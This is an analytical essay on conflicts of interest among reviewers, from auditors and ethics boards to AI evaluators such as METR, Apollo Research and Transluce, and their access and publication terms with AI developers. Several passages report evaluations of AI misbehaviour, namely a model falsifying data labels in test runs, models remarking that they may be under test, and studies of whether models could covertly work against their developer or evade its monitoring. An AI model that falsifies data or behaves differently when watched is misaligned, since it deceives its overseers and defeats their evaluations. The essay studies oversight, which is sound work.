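In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators come to share bankers' views because they see bankers as people like themselves, look up to them, or know them socially. He coined the phrase "cultural capture" for this. It is hard to test, because a regulator who agreed with the bankers on the merits would behave in the same way. The best evidence comes from auditing, where researchers could compare similar cases. *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) found that auditors of Chinese companies were more likely to give a favourable opinion when they had attended the same university as the client's executives. Those clients were also more likely to have to correct inflated profits later, so the auditors weren't simply better informed.

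However, shared beliefs don't necessarily make a reviewer lenient. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Some of Anthropic's early investors came from the same circles. Such an evaluator might trust Anthropic too readily, but might also be more alarmed about AI than the evidence warrants. A more likely problem is that the evaluator and the company worry about the same few catastrophes and pay too little attention to everything else.

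Studies disagree about whether reviewers go easy on firms they hope to work for. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms where they might have hoped to work. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcing the rules, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. The study of state and federal bank examiners also didn't support the idea that hopes of a job make reviewers lenient. Employers seem to reward different things, and an AI company might hire an evaluator for being easy to work with or for having found its worst flaws.

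AI evaluators' own standard does little to expose such moves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman knew about the talks because METR disclosed them anyway. METR's report on several AI companies, including OpenAI, credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this. The scientific journal *PNAS* has a better rule that would be easy to copy, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

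AEF-1 also does too little to address evaluators' ties to rival companies. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a company from controlling its competitor's evaluator. An evaluator controlled by a competitor would have a reason to be too harsh, which would mislead users as much as being too lenient. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

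A company can get a favorable review without influencing the reviewer, by controlling what the review covers. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and found that it covered one narrow use. It left out the facial analysis that critics had attacked. Honest reviewers can reduce the risk of misleading readers by stating what they examined. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, told readers at the start that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

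The economist George Stigler traced the problem to the rules themselves. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, because a few firms with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. For example, a detail in an audit law might be worth billions to an AI developer but affect each user too little to justify spending even an hour on it. Stigler's theory also predicts that large firms will welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

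Some people suspect AI companies of supporting regulation out of self-interest, but this is conjecture, since a company that sincerely feared AI would support many of the same rules. Carpenter and Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people often allege capture on thin evidence. They want an accuser to show what the public interest required, that the policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and worked for the change. The case of New York City's law on hiring software, which was narrowed by lobbying, comes closer to meeting this standard than most allegations of capture involving AI.

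### How reviewers serve themselves

A reviewer can serve its own interests without helping the reviewed organisation. In 2001, after a volunteer died in a study that a Johns Hopkins review board had approved, the government briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. A board that delays a useful treatment faces no similar penalty, because nobody can name the patients who would have lived. Boards therefore have a reason to protect their institution from lawsuits and penalties, even when participants gain nothing. In *Mission Creep in the IRB World* (2006), Gunsalus, Bruner and colleagues at the University of Illinois blamed such fears for much of the boards' excessive caution. Their account is plausible and comes from people who knew the system, but it is mostly testimony about motives. To test it, researchers could check whether boards become more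 demanding after a penalty at another university, when the studies they review are no riskier.

There is better evidence that boards produce paperwork of little use to participants. In *The effects of local review on informed consent documents* (2003), Burman, Breese and colleagues followed two tuberculosis trials whose consent forms a central group had already approved. The local boards made a median of more than 46 changes to each form. About 85% of the changes altered the wording but not the meaning, and the forms became longer and harder to read. A board can show an inspector a corrected form more easily than an hour's discussion of whether a study is worth its risks. AI auditors will also be tempted to put paperwork ahead of weighing risks if their overseer mainly inspects their files.

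Review bodies also tend to grow. In *Regulating Creativity*, Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007) reported that Northwestern University's review office grew from two full-time professionals in the late 1990s to more than 20 within about a decade. Many American universities also chose to apply the federal rules to research the government didn't fund. It is much less certain that reviewers expanded their remit to benefit themselves. The government had become stricter over the same period, and volunteers in privately funded studies deserve protection too. The same doubt applies in AI, where evaluators have asked every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations. This would bring evaluators work, but someone who honestly thought one evaluator would miss things would also recommend it.

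Commercial ethics boards also want to keep their clients, which pushes them towards speed and approval. The experiments on payment make this a reasonable worry, but direct evidence about the boards is scarce, partly because the four largest refused to let Klitzman study them. If sponsors left a board soon after it rejected one of their studies, that would suggest the pressure exists. An overseer could check for this by requiring sponsors and boards to hand over their records.

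## Who pays the reviewer and who chooses it

Few commercial ethics boards let researchers study them, so the best evidence on whether being paid by a client changes a reviewer's verdict comes from audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

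The audit system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

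### The Gujarat experiment

The researchers and the regulator tried out new rules on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
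- Back-checks: engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy bonuses: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

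The results for all pollutants show how reliable a pass was under each set of rules. The last row is a rough calculation from the study's figures, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really over the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reported pass was really over the limit | about 34% | about 8% |

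Under the old rules, the regulator learned little from a pass. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers tentatively valued the benefits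 at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

Nobody can say exactly how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution had been drifting down at the plants with the new rules, then jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate. The changes probably also depended on one another. If nobody had checked their readings, auditors could have taken the higher pay without doing more work. With back-checks alone, they would still have competed for clients who wanted a lenient auditor. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that central payment works by itself.

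The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. Gujarat's regulator was still convinced enough to adopt random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

### Bias that reviewers don't notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This is a danger for AI evaluators because much of their work consists of judging whether incomplete evidence supports a developer's claims. A conflict of interest can bias those judgements without the evaluator noticing, whereas an auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false.

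Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them, using 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

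The difference is modest, and the two groups' own estimates of the correct figures did not differ significantly. But nobody's real income was at stake. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents advising them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation and could earn a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had swayed them, the agents reported average shifts that together explained only about $1 million of this gap. It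 made no significant difference whether they received a flat fee, a share of the gains or a chance of future business. In a third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee and still leaned towards their clients.

The second experiment had only 56 agents, divided among three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay, and the Gujarat results are a further reason not to conclude that money doesn't matter. But the experiment suggests that removing the fee may not be enough. A reviewer who thinks of a developer as the party it is helping may favor that developer without being paid to, which is a reason to let someone other than the developer appoint the reviewer.

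### When disclosure backfires

People usually respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, calls disclosure the "one striking constant" among diverse reforms. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets everyone keep the arrangement that caused the conflict.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects the people it is meant to warn. They paid students to guess accurately the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. Advisers examined it closely, then wrote down a suggested value for a guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more from high guesses were told so in a prominent note.

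| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount what they said, or because misleading someone feels fairer after a warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough. Their average guess with disclosure looks almost perfect only because guesses that were much too high offset others that were much too low.

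The students also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a follow-up with 261 people that reduced this problem by using local houses instead. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when their conflict was not disclosed and about $255,000 when it was.

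The finding about advisers seems better supported than the one about the people they advise. Sah replicated a later experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), but both the original and the replication found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients less accurate. In six experiments, however, *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's interest could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would cost the adviser money. This pressure is a much greater worry for a patient facing a doctor than for someone reading an evaluator's report online.

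How useful a disclosure is in an AI review depends a lot on who reads it. A hospital that learns an evaluator received free use of a developer's models cannot tell how much to discount the evaluator's verdict. Other researchers can do more with such information, as Bak-Coleman did when he used METR's disclosure of job talks to criticise the evaluators' own standard. Disclosure can therefore help expose a conflict of interest, but it is a poor substitute for removing it.

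### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from work on the company's accounts. Enron could therefore influence who reviewed its accounting without changing auditors.

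Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. Stock analysts, many of whom worked for banks that wanted Enron's business, did no better than the auditors. According to Cain, 11 of the 16 who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before the bankruptcy.

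The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, also barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act gave the job of hiring them to a committee of each company's independent directors. It required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress left that out, as Duflo and colleagues note.

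Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are a useful comparison because they changed who paid them. They first sold their ratings to investors, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made this change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. The finance researchers Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mostly for bonds that promised larger fees or carried more risk.

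Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities also paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. This was partly because the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. Fees contributed too, because banks could take a security to several agencies and pay only for the rating they liked. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the largest agencies to charge for their preliminary reviews, so that they would earn something even when a bank went elsewhere.

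In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for a bolder reform, much like the Gujarat design, in which a public board would have assigned agencies to rate these complex securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. The agencies still collect most of their fees from issuers, so the strongest evidence on reviewers' pay has had little influence on the industry to which it seems most relevant.

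### Commercial ethics boards

Many American drug trials now go to commercial institutional review boards (IRBs), which are not part of a hospital or university and charge for each review. A trial's sponsor can usually choose which one to use.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of an undercover test of the system. Its staff invented a company and a gel called Adhesiabloc, which surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after operations to prevent scar tissue. They sent a fake study of the gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it as unsafe. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it without checking the false claim that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, and recorded that the gel was "probably very safe". Coast closed within weeks of the scandal.

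The GAO also invented a review board and advertised its services. A real research company asked the board to approve its part in a trial that involved invasive surgery, although nobody on the board had any medical expertise.

The test shows how easily reviewer shopping could work. Suppose each board has a 30% chance of passing a certain bad study, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a sponsor who is willing to try all three has about a 66% chance of getting an approval, and then needs to show only that approval. The test doesn't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards, because the GAO sent the fake study only to commercial boards, and two of the three rejected it.

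Requiring sponsors to disclose earlier refusals would reduce this. If a board that knew of a refusal passed the bad study only 10% of the time, the chance of approval after three attempts would fall to about 43%. Allowing only one board to decide would lower it to 30%. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors and researchers report earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006. Without such reports, it is hard to know how often shopping happens. Sponsors may rarely need to do it, since a board that fears losing a client might become lenient before anyone leaves.

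In 2023, the GAO found that commercial boards' share of reviews of new drug research had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while private equity firms had invested in the industry and boards had merged. Consolidation could help, because sponsors have fewer boards to shop among, or hurt, because investors who paid a high price for a board will want it to grow. Federal oversight was thin. Each year the FDA inspected about 130 of more than 2,000 boards, and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections carried out only three or four routine inspections. Neither agency had worked out whether that was enough, and the GAO told the department to look into ways of measuring whether boards protect research participants.

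Defenders of commercial boards have a reasonable case. The large ones meet on most working days and have full-time staff, while a university board may meet once or twice a month and rely on busy professors. When one commercial board reviews a trial for every hospital taking part, it also avoids the kind of duplication that lengthened the tuberculosis consent forms. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, argued in a 2006 debate in *PLoS Medicine* that nobody had shown for-profit boards to be less careful, and that university boards also have a conflict of interest because their employers want the research money. Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott replied that a university board at least doesn't have to compete for clients.

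The claim about speed is convincing. Commercial boards may also be just as careful, but the industry can hardly expect others to take that on trust while its largest firms refuse to be studied.

### How AI evaluators earn a living

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as industrial plants chose their auditors under Gujarat's old rules. Evaluators disagree about whether they should also accept payment from the developers.

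Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price because it thinks evaluators should earn a proper living and AI evaluation should come to resemble established industries. It accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and says that other ways of paying may become promising as the field matures. Fees let an evaluator grow without persuading donors, but there are few frontier developers, so a specialist firm could lose much of its income if one left. Such a firm also has a reputation to protect, which might keep it honest. Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough, because scandals happened in American auditing and ratings even though a handful of firms dominated both.

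METR declines the companies' money and relies mainly on donations, along with a small contract from the European Union's AI Office. It now refuses gifts from the companies' employees too, but its founder, Barnes, said in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to them if they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. The post also listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives, and that incentive remains.

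An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer in several ways. Transluce is taking no payment for a six-week pilot at OpenAI, starting in December 2026, to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the devices and workspace. It also decides whether to grant requests for further access, and must approve each member of the Transluce team.

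OpenAI can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible. But the removal of Carl Bass shows why a client's influence over individual reviewers is dangerous, even when the client doesn't choose the firm. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI turns down. Publishing any refusals of staff, without naming the people refused, would make the power to screen them harder to misuse too.

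The two organisations also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose this work if the pilot goes badly for OpenAI, much as a paid auditor could lose a contract that is due for renewal. Transluce is also tied to developers through its software. In its appeal for donations, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce says that developers have used its systems to align models such as Anthropic's Claude 4. If it later evaluated a model that its tools had helped to shape, it would partly be judging its own work.

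Unpaid evaluators need the companies' cooperation as well as their computers. METR offered the companies in its early 2026 risk report a "silent exit option", partly to keep good relations with them. This let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. The offer probably made companies more willing to take part. But if the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is, and readers won't know that any companies are missing.

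Access can also limit what an evaluator's staff say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that employees who comment on AI companies must rely only on public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about what a company's models can do except in official communications. These rules protect secrets that companies have shared, but they sometimes leave the people who know most about a company less free to discuss it than outsiders.

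Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers, at a time when those companies' pay was rising steeply. A donor-funded evaluator that can't match their salaries will keep losing people to the companies it reviews, or have to rely on people willing to earn much less. Refusing fees from those companies doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse.

A common fund could pay evaluators properly without letting any one company reward them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the paper's spending figures, that was roughly $10–50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators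 who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

This plan covers both who pays the reviewer and who chooses it, so it is better than a rule about fees alone. Its weakness is the fund's independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Companies that could stop contributing whenever they liked would still have indirect influence over the evaluators. A compulsory levy or a government budget would fix that, but either would need a law.

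The other parts of the Gujarat package are harder to copy. Random assignment makes little sense when few evaluators have the necessary skills and each needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work, and an overseer could choose among qualified evaluators instead of assigning them at random. Back-checks would suit tests of a model, because a second team could repeat the tests on the same version. They would work less well for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low, because the second team could not measure the true risk. A bonus for accuracy would then reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, and those with the same training might agree on the same wrong answer.

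## What reviewers may see and what they may publish

A reviewer who refuses a company's money can still mislead the public if the company decides what the reviewer sees or removes what the reviewer writes. The terms between AI developers and evaluators on access and publication have changed quickly since early 2025. Evaluators who once had a few days or weeks with an almost finished model now sometimes read internal records and question staff, and they have more freedom to publish their conclusions. But much of what they now see is secret, so they often can't show readers why they reached those conclusions.

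### Short tests and approved reports

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. Hurried tests tend to make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that later in 2025, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

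Short tests have continued in 2026. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But 41–51% of samples included a remark by Astra that it might be undergoing a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Someone who saw only the two percentages would have taken them as evidence that Astra was better aligned, so it mattered that Apollo could also publish its doubts.

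Outside testers have not always been free to publish their findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. One clause required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything from their work. Confidential information included an unreleased model's outputs, any work the testers based on them, and the terms of the contract. Another excerpt let researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval, but tests that could influence a release have to use pre-release versions.

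OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gave METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 as an example. METR said in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI used this power to change a finding, but outsiders would have no way of knowing, because they can't tell a blocked report from one that was never written. It is sensible to let a company point out factual errors, but the company doesn't need a right of approval to do that.

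OpenAI handled another review from the same period better. Before it released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see what the reviewers had asked for and judge OpenAI's reasons.

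### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report from Anthropic rather than testing a model. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. For its next review, in March 2026, METR again saw text that Anthropic had removed from the public version, this time five passages. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages matter, even if it can't reveal what they contain.

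METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic acknowledged that automating many kinds of research could be dangerous, but it focused on AI research, the field it understood best, as an early proxy for the others. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR had already criticised in March.

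The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which in the survey meant a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the results could have looked just as reassuring, even though 40% is far from "very low".

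The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed hard when it questioned the five employees again, but METR had seen only summaries of those conversations. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

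METR also found a counting error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one didn't answer. The mistake was small, but outsiders couldn't have found it from the public report.

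Anthropic planned to correct the error, so METR published two versions of its review: one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the expected changes. METR recommended reading the first. This is a good practice for other evaluators, because a company that quietly fixes every mistake before publication can make a useful review look unnecessary.

A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic was trying to show that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could greatly accelerate research without doing all of it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

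Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Some of the most reassuring evidence therefore existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR's review was a valuable check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it came too late to inform the release. It also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

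Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Throughout the process, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. That made the veto less dangerous than OpenAI's approval right, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR also published its report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could use. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response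 to their comments.

In exchange for this editorial freedom, METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

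METR admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with the companies also affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to dispute. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is normal good practice, but it biases the report if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, because a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, or a customer choosing between them, would want to know whose monitoring was worst. METR was open about these limits and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

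### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR had much deeper access in its next project at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers who could explain them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

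METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

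The private evidence also revealed a problem with what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

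Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the speedup and its view, from a companion review, that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to say when a redaction affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

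Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under older and apparently worse terms. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the extensive data behind the November assessment. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because companies that share little with evaluators also have less to redact.

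### OpenAI's embedded pilots

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their main terms, drawn largely from Transluce's announcement and the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz collected.

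| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | What happens inside models during training | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitoring is planned | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Length | Four months, six people | — | Two assessments planned | Six weeks |
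| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Models' internal workings | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records |
| Staff contact | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some employees, according to OpenAI | Works on site; OpenAI provides a point of contact |
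| Payment | Apollo usually charges a fee | — | METR doesn't accept payment | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
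| Escalation | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Unlike the other projects, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. By the accountants' definition, work done mainly for the company under review is closer to advice than to assurance, though it may still make OpenAI's models safer.

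Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although the best reason to put evaluators inside a company is that unreleased models may be dangerous. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed badly on such a model, its public report could describe only similar problems in released models. The board's safety committee will receive the full findings, so someone outside management will know about the problem even if the public doesn't.

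Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it could confirm it from the records it can see. If it couldn't, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes candid employees less useful to Apollo.

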